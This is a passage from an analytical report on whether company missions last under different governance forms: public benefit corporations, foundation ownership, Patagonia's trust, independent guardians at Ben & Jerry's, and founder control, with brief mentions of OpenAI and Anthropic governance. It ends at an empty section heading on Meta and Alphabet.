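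Dammann suspected that inexperienced lawyers explained part of the weakness. Only two law firms had advised more than one PBC on going public. For each earlier PBC listing a firm had worked on, the next charter was about nine percentage points more likely to have a supermajority rule or unequal votes. He concluded that the form was still developing and that lawmakers should wait before tightening the statute. But the pattern rests on 19 companies, and founders who wanted a strong charter may have hired the most experienced firm.

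### Vague purposes and missing reports

A supermajority rule offers little protection if the public benefit it protects is vaguely defined. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon (2021) found that, apart from its stated purpose, a PBC differs little from an ordinary company in who controls it. They also judged most of the stated purposes of the most economically important PBCs too vague and aspirational to carry legal weight or reliably constrain the company.

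Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, is a good example. The benefits in its charter are to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs where it operates. Almost any successful software company could claim as much, so a coder would mark this purpose as uncodable.

The reports could in principle make a vague purpose easier to check, since they have to include standards and facts. The evidence on compliance is old and poor. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that only 8% of the benefit corporations in his sample had produced a report, according to Dorff and colleagues. None of the four state laws covering these companies required them to file the report with the state or set an explicit penalty for failing to write one. Most of the companies were new and probably small, so the rate may be higher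 among large PBCs today. Outsiders can't easily check the rate for Delaware companies, because the statement goes only to stockholders.

### Listed PBCs that were sold, failed or reverted

The first PBC to list was Laureate Education, a for-profit university company, in February 2017. Three more followed in 2020, and ten in 2021, when investors were buying new shares of every kind. Dammann's yearly figures show three leaving the stock market by the end of 2023, one in 2022 and two in 2023. (The entries add up to 20 companies, not 19, so the total is uncertain by one.)

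Three companies fit the dates. Zymergen, a synthetic biology company, raised at least $500 million when it listed in 2021, according to Mintz (2021). Zymergen's main product disappointed, and its competitor Ginkgo Bioworks bought it in 2022. AppHarvest, which grew vegetables in giant greenhouses, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Investors took GreenLight Biosciences private the same year.

Allbirds is the clearest case of a listed company giving up public benefit status. It had been a PBC since 2015 (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026, *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*) and listed in 2021. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million, about 1% of its peak market value. On 15 April it announced that it would become an AI computing company, although it had no experience in the field, and asked its shareholders to delete the environmental purpose from its charter. Its shares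 rose about 600% that day (Wahba, 2026, *From wool sneakers to GPUs*).

On 3 June, Allbirds' shareholders approved the charter amendment by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, or 99.9% in favour (Allbirds, *Form 8-K*, 2026). It would also have passed under the old two-thirds rule, provided that enough shares were voted. The company is now called Smartbird, and two weeks after the vote it had no customers or data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*.

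Under the coding rules, Allbirds abandoned its purpose on 3 June 2026. By then the shoe business had already failed, and an environmental purpose written for wool shoes had little to do with renting out computer chips, so the episode doesn't show a profitable company dropping an expensive mission. The brand's new owner took on no duty to the environment, because PBC status belongs to the company, not to its products.

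That makes at least four departures among the 19, or 21%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 43%. Only one of the four is a reversion, or 5%, with an interval of 1% to 25%. The 19 have spent a little under 100 company-years on the stock market between them, so if no others have left since 2023, they reverted at about 1% a year. (Elon Musk's private AI company, xAI, has reportedly dropped the status as well.)

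The public promises counted earlier broke at about 6% a year under the strict coding, roughly six times the rate at which PBCs have reverted to ordinary corporations. This doesn't show that PBC status makes a mission six times safer, because reversion is a rare and late sign of a lost mission. A company that wants to neglect its stated benefit has little reason to hold a public vote first, since the law lets it neglect the benefit quietly. Most of these companies have also been listed for only about five years.

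### Etsy, Kickstarter and Veeva

Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, listed in April 2015 as a certified B Corp. Certified companies must publish their scores and recertify every three years. Growth then slowed, and investors complained about Etsy's costs. In 2017 the company fired Chad Dickerson, its chief executive of six years, closed the team that monitored its social and environmental work, and let the certification lapse. Employees were in tears at the change of direction, according to a New York Times account cited by Dammann.

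Investor pressure only partly explains why Etsy gave up its certification. B Lab requires companies to become PBCs where state law allows it, and Etsy was an ordinary Delaware corporation. Converting would have required the approval of two-thirds of all its voting stock, and no listed company had ever converted. The same two-thirds rule applied to companies that wanted to give up PBC status.

Etsy stated accurately in its listing documents that it was a certified B Corp but did not promise to remain one, so a coder would leave it off the list of 14 promises. The lapse in certification still matters to a forecaster because it came only two years after Etsy went public, much sooner than most of the broken promises on that list. Shareholders saw no obvious penalty. Etsy's share price rose more than tenfold over the next four years, though the pandemic's boom in online shopping contributed a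 lot to that rise.

Kickstarter, where people raise money for creative projects, became a PBC in 2015 and, like Ello, put checkable promises in its charter. It promised never to sell users' data, to avoid tax loopholes, and to give 5% of its after-tax profit to arts education and to groups fighting inequality. Its founders had said that they did not want to sell the company or take it public, and it is still private. Kickstarter is good evidence that a PBC can write a precise purpose, but weaker evidence that such a purpose lasts under pressure, because it has never faced the demands that public shareholders made of Etsy.

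Unlike Etsy, Veeva became a PBC. It converted in January 2021, six months after Delaware lowered the threshold for doing so, and was the first listed company to convert, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*. The biotech company United Therapeutics converted later that year. Veeva was already large and profitable, and its stated purpose is roughly to do what its customers pay for, so its record shows that shareholders will accept PBC status when it costs them nothing.

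### Whether the form has value as a signal

One reading of this record is that the PBC form allows a company to pursue a mission but does not require it to. The statute, the weak charters and the missing reports all support that reading. On this view, the mission depends on the founders and whoever holds the votes, as it would have without the PBC form.

The label may instead work as a signal. Staff, customers and investors who care about the mission may choose a PBC over its competitors, and a company that attracted them this way would suffer if it disappointed them. The best evidence comes from venture capital. Dorff and colleagues obtained the full list of PBCs from Delaware's Secretary of State and checked each one for outside investment between 2013 and 2019. They found 295 funded companies, which had raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 rounds from 1,076 investors. Most of the money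 came from ordinary profit-seeking firms. The rounds were slightly smaller than usual, and investors favoured companies that sell to consumers.

Investors who expected the mission to reduce their returns would presumably have stayed away. Dorff and colleagues suspected that PBC status was a secondary consideration for investors. An investor who likes a company's founders and product may tolerate the legal form, and one who backs a consumer brand may think the label helps sell it. The researchers saw the tilt towards consumer companies as possible evidence of "purpose washing", in which a company uses the label for publicity while pursuing only profit, but they also considered other explanations.

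Chen and Mezzanotti studied a longer period and used a proper comparison group. By the end of 2024, founders had registered more than 6,000 PBCs in Delaware, about 1% of new corporations there. Of these start-ups, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of ordinary ones. The gap remained after they controlled for industry, year and location and excluded specialist "impact" investors, who look for social benefits as well as profit. Nearly 80% of the companies that converted to a PBC and raised venture capital converted after the first investment. Venture investors can usually veto such a change, so they evidently did not object.

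Two further tests point to investors' preferences as the cause. Venture firms backed more PBCs when they raised funds with a stated social aim, and fewer in states that stopped public pension funds from weighing social and environmental factors. If PBC status simply made companies more profitable, neither should have affected how many PBCs the firms backed. Chen and Mezzanotti concluded that PBC status helps founders with a mission find investors who share it, which would give the label value.

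However, that value depends on investors' enthusiasm for social and environmental goals. New PBC registrations have declined modestly since 2020, and Chen and Mezzanotti link the drop to that enthusiasm fading. Investors who welcome a mission at the start are also unlikely to be voting ten years later, since venture firms sell their shares once a company goes public. Support from employees may not be enough either, as Etsy's social work was not saved by how much its employees cared about it.

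Neither study of venture funding measured whether PBCs kept their missions. Chen and Mezzanotti found that venture-backed PBCs were sold or listed at least as successfully as comparable companies, and took this as evidence against "window-dressing". But a successful sale or listing shows only that investors did well, not whether the company helped the people its mission was meant to serve.

The closest thing to evidence on conduct is a comparison in Dammann's paper, which uses scores from Refinitiv, a financial data firm that rates how companies treat workers, communities and the environment. Only nine of the PBCs had scores, and they averaged 0.30, compared with 0.34 for 145 ordinary companies. The difference could easily be due to chance, and many scholars distrust such ratings. Still, if PBC status went with much better behaviour, the PBCs would probably not have scored lower. Learning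 only that a company is a PBC should therefore barely change a forecaster's estimate of whether it will keep its mission.

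## Companies owned by foundations, trusts and nonprofits

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can profit by selling it to a buyer who doesn't care about its mission. Many founders in northern Europe have removed this incentive by giving a controlling stake to an industrial foundation, a self-governing nonprofit that owns or controls a business. Heineken, Ikea and Bosch all have owners of roughly this kind. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) reported in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that Danish industrial foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the shipping company Maersk, the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

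### Why nobody inside a foundation gains from a sale

A founder typically sets up the foundation near the end of his life, instead of leaving the company to his heirs or selling it. He cannot take the gift back. Denmark's *Lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, published in the official gazette, Lovtidende, defines a commercial foundation as a body whose assets are irrevocably separate from the founder's, with purposes fixed in its charter and a management independent of him. The founder picks the first board, and after that the board usually elects its own members. Some charters reserve seats for the founder's descendants. At the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board.

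If a bidder offered twice the market price for a foundation's company, the money would go to the foundation, not to its directors. The directors normally own no shares in the company, hold no share options and receive a fixed fee, which Danish law limits to what is normal for the work. Hansmann and Thomsen found that directors of foundations that control listed companies earn about a third of what the directors of listed companies earn. Foundation directors therefore receive the same fee however they vote on a sale, and selling may leave them with a much less interesting job. Philea (2026), a European association of foundations, described the arrangement as "an asset-owning institution without owners".

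In Hart and Zingales's model, a company's mission can fail because no small shareholder's sale decides whether it survives. A foundation with most of the votes prevents this kind of failure because it does decide, so its board has to take responsibility.

The same design leaves the directors almost unsupervised. Shareholders cannot remove them. The Danish regulator checks only that a foundation obeys the law and its charter, and can replace directors only for gross violations. Private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement. Studies have found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as other Danish companies, although economists would expect them to drift into waste. Hansmann and Thomsen warned that this comparison may overstate how well the foundations' companies perform, because foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop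 out of the data.

Hansmann and Thomsen also compared 110 foundation-owned companies with each other. The companies did better when their foundation's structure kept its board at some distance from the company's managers and focused on results. This may be because managers find a distant board harder to win over, or because its directors identify more strongly with the founder's wishes. Hansmann and Thomsen could not separate the two explanations with their data.

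### How long foundation-owned companies last

The best-known figure for these companies comes from *Industrial foundations live forever*, a 2015 press release from Copenhagen Business School. It reported that 60% of foundation-owned companies reach the age of fifty, compared with 10% of similar companies with other owners. These survival rates convert to hazard rates of 1.0% and 4.5% a year.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the same research project, reports a smaller gap. It followed 394 foundation-owned companies and about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012, and estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive past forty years, compared with 10% of the others. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, since every company that reaches fifty has already passed forty. The published paper is the better source,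 and it implies a hazard rate of 3.0% a year for foundation-owned companies and 5.6% for the others.

The table compares these estimates with two others. One covers only companies that had already reached age thirty. The other comes from *Have the Danish Enterprise Foundations Reached a Break Point?* (Thomsen and Levorsen, 2023), which paired 95 foundation-owned companies with 95 others of similar size in the same industry.

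| Comparison | Foundation-owned, surviving | Others, surviving | Yearly hazard rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release: birth to age 50 | 60% | 10% | 1.0% and 4.5% |
| Published paper: birth to age 40 | 30% | 10% | 3.0% and 5.6% |
| Published paper: age 30 to age 60 | 70% | 20% | 1.2% and 5.2% |
| Matched pairs: 2004 to 2017 | 94% | 61% | 0.5% and 3.7% |

In every row the foundation-owned companies last longer, but the advantage ranges from about twofold to more than sevenfold. In the published paper, a company counts as surviving until it closes, goes bankrupt or is absorbed by another company, so a foundation that refuses to sell improves its company's measured survival by definition. A merger or acquisition also counts as a loss in the matched pairs.

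### Size, age and family ownership

Foundation-owned companies are much larger than others, averaging 817 employees compared with 38 in the 2018 paper, and large companies fail less often. But size does not fully explain the gap in survival. Among the 95 pairs matched on size and industry, 6 foundation-owned companies had dropped out of the data by 2017, compared with 37 of their counterparts. The 95% intervals for these dropout rates, 3% to 13% and 30% to 49%, are far apart. Thomsen and Levorsen did not match on age or kind of owner. Several industrial foundations, including the Carlsberg Foundation, helped fund their research, and Thomsen holds a professorship named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation. These ties are no reason to dismiss the counts, but an independent repeat would be valuable.

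Age is a more serious problem. A typical founder might set up the foundation some thirty years after starting the company, so companies that failed earlier never had the chance to become foundation-owned. This is the same error as crediting a special share with the years before a company adopted it. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that foundations have no effect at all, that every company has a 4.5% chance a year of disappearing, and that founders create foundations only for companies that reach thirty. About 10% of all companies would then reach fifty, but so would

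0.955²⁰ = 40%

of the companies with foundations. A useless foundation could thus produce more than half of the gap in the press release.

Counting only from age thirty removes much of this head start. Of the companies alive at that age, 30% of the foundation-owned ones no longer existed by age sixty, compared with 80% of the others. The comparison still favours foundations whose founders waited longer than thirty years, and it is also between large companies and mostly small ones.

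Family companies are a tougher comparison, because families also tend to hold on. Thomsen and colleagues tested this with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of ownership while holding other measured differences constant. They allowed for assets, staff, profits, industry and year, but not for the company's age. Their coefficients translate into these differences in the odds that a company closes or disappears into another in a given year:

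- Against all other companies, foundation ownership went with 36% lower odds.
- Against other companies with at least 100 employees, the odds were 58% lower.
- Against family companies, the odds were 29% lower, but the margin of error runs from 55% lower to 14% higher.

When the comparison is with family companies, the estimated effect shrinks only a little, but the data are too thin to distinguish it from zero. Thomsen and colleagues wrote that the effect disappears, which is slightly too strong. The study counted a family as an owner if it held as little as 5% of the shares, so the group includes many companies that no family firmly controls. Foundations held their stakes more steadily than families did, and the difference was statistically significant.

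The direction of cause is also uncertain. Founders may choose a foundation because their company is already stable, and Thomsen and colleagues thought it very likely that some do. Until 1987 a founder who gave his shares to a foundation could also escape inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes, so many probably had motives besides the company's future. If foundation ownership does make companies more stable, one plausible reason is financial caution. Equity, the money that owners have put in or left in the business, funded 52% of the assets of foundation-owned companies and 42% of those of other companies. A company with less debt can survive a bad year without finding a new owner.

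Forecasters can more easily defend an estimate that the yearly risk of losing independence falls by a third to a half than the claim in the press release that these companies live five times longer. Even that estimate applies to mature companies that could pay for most of their own growth. Foundations dislike issuing new shares because it dilutes their control, and Thomsen and colleagues cautioned that the model doesn't suit every company, since it requires a solid base of equity and enough cash flow to finance much of the expansion. Few young technology companies have that much equity or cash flow.

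### What the foundation exists to protect

A company can survive for a century without having a public mission. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, by Schroeder and Thomsen, lists the typical goals of these foundations as the company's survival, philanthropy and support for the founding family. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which controls a Danish paint maker, is typical. The foundation's purpose is to secure the company's continuation "on a sound business and economic basis", and it gives to charity only as far as it has fulfilled that purpose. The Danish survival rates therefore directly measure whether a founder's mission was kept if that mission was to keep the company going, but not if it was to help outsiders at the company's expense.

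There is less evidence on outsiders. Thomsen and Levorsen found that the largest foundations gave away about 0.84% of their assets a year from 2004 to 2011 and 0.98% a year afterward. The rate rose even though their companies' growth slowed sharply in the later period. Copenhagen Business School reported that employees of foundation-owned companies are better paid and better educated than others, although larger companies tend to pay more regardless of who owns them. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compared such companies with matching family businesses and found that they hired and fired at about the same rate.

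Bosch, the German engineering company, separates ownership of its capital from voting control. The charitable Robert Bosch Foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no vote, while an industrial trust with almost no capital holds about 93% of the votes. The trust's members include current and former Bosch managers. This arrangement dates from 1964 and has kept the company independent and off the stock exchange, while Bosch's dividends to the foundation pay for hospitals, research and schools. It has not prevented all misconduct. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million over its part in the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers used software to cheat pollution tests.

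Novo Nordisk's foundation has shown that a patient owner can also be demanding. Through a holding company, it has about 77% of the votes with a little over a quarter of the shares. In 2025 the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had collapsed. The foundation pressed for faster change, and that October the company's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with it. The foundation's own chairman, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over the company's board. None of this breached the foundation's purpose, which includes giving the company a stable basis. But in this case the foundation put commercial pressure on the company instead of shielding it. The 2018 data show a milder version of the same pattern. Foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often than other companies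 did, but they reacted more strongly than family companies after a loss.

A foundation with a charitable purpose may have a good reason to sell its company. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which supports a school for children from poor families, has held most of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company for about a century. In 2002 its trustees put the company up for sale. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey shares, and a sale would have made the school's income safer. The trustees would not have received the money themselves. The town of Hershey objected, Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order against the sale, and the trustees dropped the plan even though the chewing gum company Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion.

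The trust's purpose was to support the school, and keeping the company was only a means to that end, so the trustees could believe they were being faithful to the trust while they prepared to sell. To judge what a foundation will defend, a coder should read the purpose clause in its charter and look for an explicit bar on selling the shares.

### Patagonia's transfer in 2022

American founders rarely use the Danish model. Hansmann and Thomsen explained that since 1969, tax law has stopped private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business's voting shares. The Hershey trust is unusual in that it still controls its company.

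Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, found a way around the limit in September 2022. He and his family gave up the whole company, which was worth about $3 billion, in two parts:

- All of the voting shares, 2% of the total, went to the new Patagonia Purpose Trust, which exists to protect the company's values.
- All of the non-voting shares, the other 98%, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that campaigns and spends money on the environment. It is not a private foundation, so the 20% limit does not apply to it.

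Patagonia pays the profit it does not reinvest to the Holdfast Collective. The company expected at the time that this would be about $100 million a year. The Chouinards paid about $17.5 million in tax on the gift to the trust and received no income tax deduction for the gift to the collective.

Patagonia's ownership split resembles Bosch's. The trust can refuse a takeover bid, and the people who run it have no shares to sell. The collective would benefit from a high price, but it has no vote. A purpose trust also avoids part of Hershey's difficulty, because its duty is to the company's purpose, and making a charity richer would not fulfil that duty. Its weak point is that it depends on the people who guide it. These are the family and its advisers, and a founder who believes in the mission is still alive to pick them. Patagonia had also been profitable for years and had no outside investors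 waiting for their money, so the transfer mainly guarded against future temptation. The arrangement is a little over four years old, so it is a censored case and provides very little evidence about how such a trust behaves after the founder has gone.

### The .org registry and edX

In two other cases, a nonprofit owned a technology service outright and agreed to sell it. The board members could not keep the proceeds, because the law forbids the people who control a nonprofit from distributing its earnings among themselves. But the nonprofits stood to gain a great deal of money, and they could argue that they would spend it well.

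The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open access to the internet, controlled the Public Interest Registry, which manages web addresses ending in .org. There are more than 10 million of these addresses, and many belong to charities. In November 2019 the society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The society planned to fund itself with income from an endowment instead of depending on a single business. Charities feared higher prices and weaker protection for controversial groups. Ethos offered to limit price rises for eight years and to set up an advisory council.

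The charities that used .org addresses had no vote on the proposed sale. However, the registry's contract to run .org required the consent of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system, to any change of control. In April 2020 the attorney general of California, where ICANN is incorporated, urged it to refuse, and it did so on 30 April. Its board objected to replacing a public-interest owner with one answerable to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the deal would put on the registry. A coder should record the nonprofit ownership of .org as kept, with a note that the owner had tried to end it, as Synadia tried to do with NATS.

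Harvard and MIT launched edX in 2012 as a nonprofit that put university courses online, many of them free. In June 2021 they agreed to sell it for $800 million to 2U, a publicly traded company that helps universities run online degrees. They planned to put the money into a nonprofit working on unequal access to education. 2U promised to keep a free way to take courses and to run edX as a public benefit company. Some professors protested that the universities were handing over a public good and that the teachers whose courses had built edX had no say. The sale closed in November 2021.

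Massachusetts law required edX to notify the state's attorney general, who can challenge a charity's sale of its main assets, but no outsider held a contractual veto like ICANN's. The two universities that controlled the seller would also direct the use of the proceeds. The promises that came with the deal then depended on 2U, which had borrowed heavily to buy edX. 2U's shares lost almost all their value, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in July 2024, less than three years after the purchase. Its lenders took control. A strict coder would mark edX's nonprofit purpose as abandoned on the day the sale closed, while a lenient one would mark it as diluted for as long as the free courses remained.

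Two sales that made headlines are not enough to estimate a rate, but they suggest what to look for. Neither nonprofit's board protected the service from a sale that promised money for other good causes. At .org, as at Hershey, the obstacle was an outsider who had the legal power to object and would receive none of the proceeds. State attorneys general were in the same position when OpenAI restructured.

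## Independent mission guardians and founders who keep the votes

The .org registry and the Hershey company stayed with their owners because outsiders could object to a sale. A few companies have put such people inside the company as mission guardians, who have power over the company to protect its mission and are not chosen by its investors. Other companies rely on founders who keep enough votes to overrule everyone else. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, has tried both approaches.

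Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. It went public in 1984, and they kept control through shares with unequal voting rights. They paid living wages, opposed the use of growth hormone in dairy cows, and described their aim as a "double dip" of profits and people. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak and buyers were interested. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The law alone did not force the sale, because Vermont expressly let directors weigh the community's interests and the value of staying independent.

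### What the guardians received in 2000

To buy Ben & Jerry's, Unilever accepted a board on which it could always be outvoted. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) believe that no company had given guardians such power over investors before. The contracts divided control as follows.

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Nine of the 11 board seats | The independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only by their own majority |
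| The other two seats | Unilever |
| The social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| Use of the brand name | The board could block a use that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |
| The chief executive, finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

The directors could therefore object to decisions, but everyone who carried them out answered to a chief executive Unilever had appointed.

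For two decades this worked fairly well. The company sold flavours that supported Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change. When the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, the directors objected, and by their account Unilever kept it open. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever, but the two sides settled their disputes in private.

### The fight over sales in Israel

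Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territory Israel controlled beyond its 1967 borders. From about 2014, activists pressed the company's board to stop sales in that territory. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018, and in 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

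On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added to the announcement that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to this addition and told NBC that it broke the acquisition agreement.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund held $111 million of its stock. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for forcing changes at underperforming companies, bought shares and advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott. In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the Hebrew brand names, the right to register Arabic ones, and whatever else he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories.

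The directors sued Unilever within days. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. Mittal chose groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever refused to pay them, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking their statements about Gaza. They later added a claim that it had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied the claims.

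### How the independent board ended

Unilever had announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands into a new company. That company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, listed in December 2025 and rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws around the same time. The new bylaws set a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

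In August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and claim the missing payments for themselves. The 2000 deal had thus given the directors seats for life but no reliable way to defend them in court.

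Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled plans to replace its charitable foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen called the appointments improper and that a spokeswoman said they followed the merger agreement. The foundation had been receiving about $5 million a year until Unilever cut off its funding in 2025 in a dispute over an audit. It will suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless a court rules in its favour, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026). *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) quotes Magnum as saying it was "firmly committed" to providing funding.

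The founders are now trying to separate the brand from its parent company, Magnum, as Neerman (2026) reported in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*. The dispute has not visibly hurt Magnum, whose revenue rose 12.1% in the third quarter.

A coder could date the end of the guardians' protection to June 2022, when Unilever overrode them on the brand name, or to January 2026, when the last of them left. A lenient coder might call the protection diluted rather than ended, since independent directors sit on the board again, although the owner helped choose them. Even if it ended in June 2022, the protection lasted almost 22 years, longer than any of the eight broken promises on the list of 14.

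### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Most critics of guardians expect them to give in to daily pressure from founders, investors and staff. A company can reward managers for profit, but nobody can measure "benefit to society" well enough to pay people for it, so guardians gain nothing personally by resisting.

Fried and Reiter accept this, but they argue that the same independence can lead guardians to overreach. Investors cannot dismiss them, so nobody corrects a bad judgment before it does harm. They call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians hurt the investors and also defeat their own purpose. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors set out to end sales in the territories, but Zinger went from licensee to permanent owner. Fried and Reiter also include OpenAI in this category, because the board that had dismissed Sam Altman lost most of its members when he returned.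 They therefore favour letting investors remove guardians, as Anthropic lets a supermajority of its shareholders do.

The argument is right that unaccountable people can misjudge their own power, but the Ben & Jerry's evidence is weaker than Fried and Reiter suggest:

- **The loss to investors.** Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in July 2021, but it published disappointing results in the same weeks, and rising commodity costs had cut its forecast. Its chief executive's departure a year later also followed a failed attempt to buy a large healthcare business.
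- **The mission.** Fried and Reiter say that the historical mission did not extend to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Yet the mission statement they reproduce also aims to "eliminate injustices" in "international communities". The same statement calls the mission "nonpartisan", which helps their side.
- **Who defeated the purpose.** It was Unilever that gave Zinger permanent rights. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the danger of a parent company that nobody checks. On that reading the guardians had too little power.

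Fried also disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The small number of cases is a larger problem. Fried and Reiter found only two companies with fully insulated guardians, meaning investors cannot remove them, and both companies had a public crisis. Two out of two gives an estimated crisis rate of 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, with a lower bound of only 22%. Counting years is more informative. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its first open crisis, and OpenAI went under five after it created its for-profit arm. Two crises in roughly 26 years is a rate of 8% a year, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 28%. That interval is wide enough to fit almost any view of guardians.

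Fried and Reiter left Patagonia and Bosch off their list because those companies have no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey because their owners' purposes depend on profit. They kept only companies whose missions people understood from the start to conflict sharply with investors' interests. Ben & Jerry's fits that rule poorly, because they also wrote that nobody in 2000 would have imagined the later fight there.

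Cases where guardians succeed without a public crisis are hard to find, because shareholder agreements are often private and arguments won in private don't reach the news. If the directors had retired in 2020, few people outside the company would have known how much power they had. The news agency Reuters is a similar, well-documented case. When it listed in 1984, it gave a special share to a separate company whose trustees protect its independence and freedom from bias. Those trustees accepted a takeover by Thomson in 2008, and the share still exists. Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that unbiased news is what Reuters sells, so the conflict with investors is mild. The example still suggests that crises would be less frequent in a sample that included more kinds of guardians.

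### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Unilever could overrule the guardians because it controlled the staff, the contracts and the money. At an AI company, staff and suppliers may hold that kind of power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "superstakeholders" and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built their defences against shareholders, but that these groups can stop the work by leaving.

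The chapter traces the problem to young companies paying skilled engineers, and sometimes suppliers of computing power, partly in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. An engineer paid only a salary prefers a stable employer, but one with shares gains from risky growth and knows that a competitor will hire her if the company fails. In early 2024 a share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, an employee's $1 million in shares would have grown to about $2.8 million. A supplier can have even more leverage. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

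The chapter considers two remedies. A company could grant staff more shares if it meets safety goals, but someone has to measure safety, and the usual three-year period for meeting such goals is much shorter than the time some dangers take to appear. It could also borrow on unusual terms and pay staff in cash. One proposed bond need not be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the shares of everyone who pushed them to do so. Both bonds need lenders willing to accept a poor return, and companies that spend billions may not find enough of them.

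The mechanism is plausible and explains how guardians can lose without a shareholder vote, but the chapter acknowledges that its account of the OpenAI board's reasoning is speculative. Owning shares also doesn't make every employee indifferent to the mission, since some people choose an employer for its mission. A forecaster should therefore ask who could stop the company's work within a week, and what those people own.

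### How many founders stay in charge

Guardians are rare, so most companies that want to protect a mission rely on their founders. Eric Ries thinks this is unreliable. *How to build a company that withstands any era*, the Lenny's Newsletter introduction to an interview with him, says that "only 20% of founders remain CEO three years post-IPO". It also says that 80% of venture-backed founders are "ousted within three years of going public". These claims differ, because a founder can stop being CEO without being ousted, and the page cites no study for either.

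The first figure matches *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?* (2020), by Brian Broughman and the same Jesse Fried, which used data on about 18,000 start-ups. Among the companies that reached an IPO, 60% of founders were no longer chief executive by then. Half of the others lasted three more years:

40% × 50% = 20%.

Out of 100 founders whose companies listed, about 60 had stepped down as chief executive before the IPO, 20 stepped down in the next three years, and 20 still had the job. It is therefore correct that 20% are still chief executive three years after listing, but wrong that 80% are ousted within those three years, because most of the departures came before the IPO. A founder who is still chief executive at the IPO has about a 50% chance of leaving the job within three years, or 21% a year.

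"Ousted" is also too strong for a count of who still has the job, since some founders retire or choose to hand over. The word may come partly from Noam Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), which studied 212 American start-ups and concluded that four out of five founders are forced to step down. That conclusion covers founders in general, most of whom never take a company public.

Neither study measured whether a mission survived, or whether founders who left the top job kept their votes. Google is an example of how much those votes can matter. Eric Schmidt was chief executive before the IPO, so Brin and Page would count as founders who had lost the top job, yet they kept their ten-vote shares.

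### Founder votes at Meta and Alphabet

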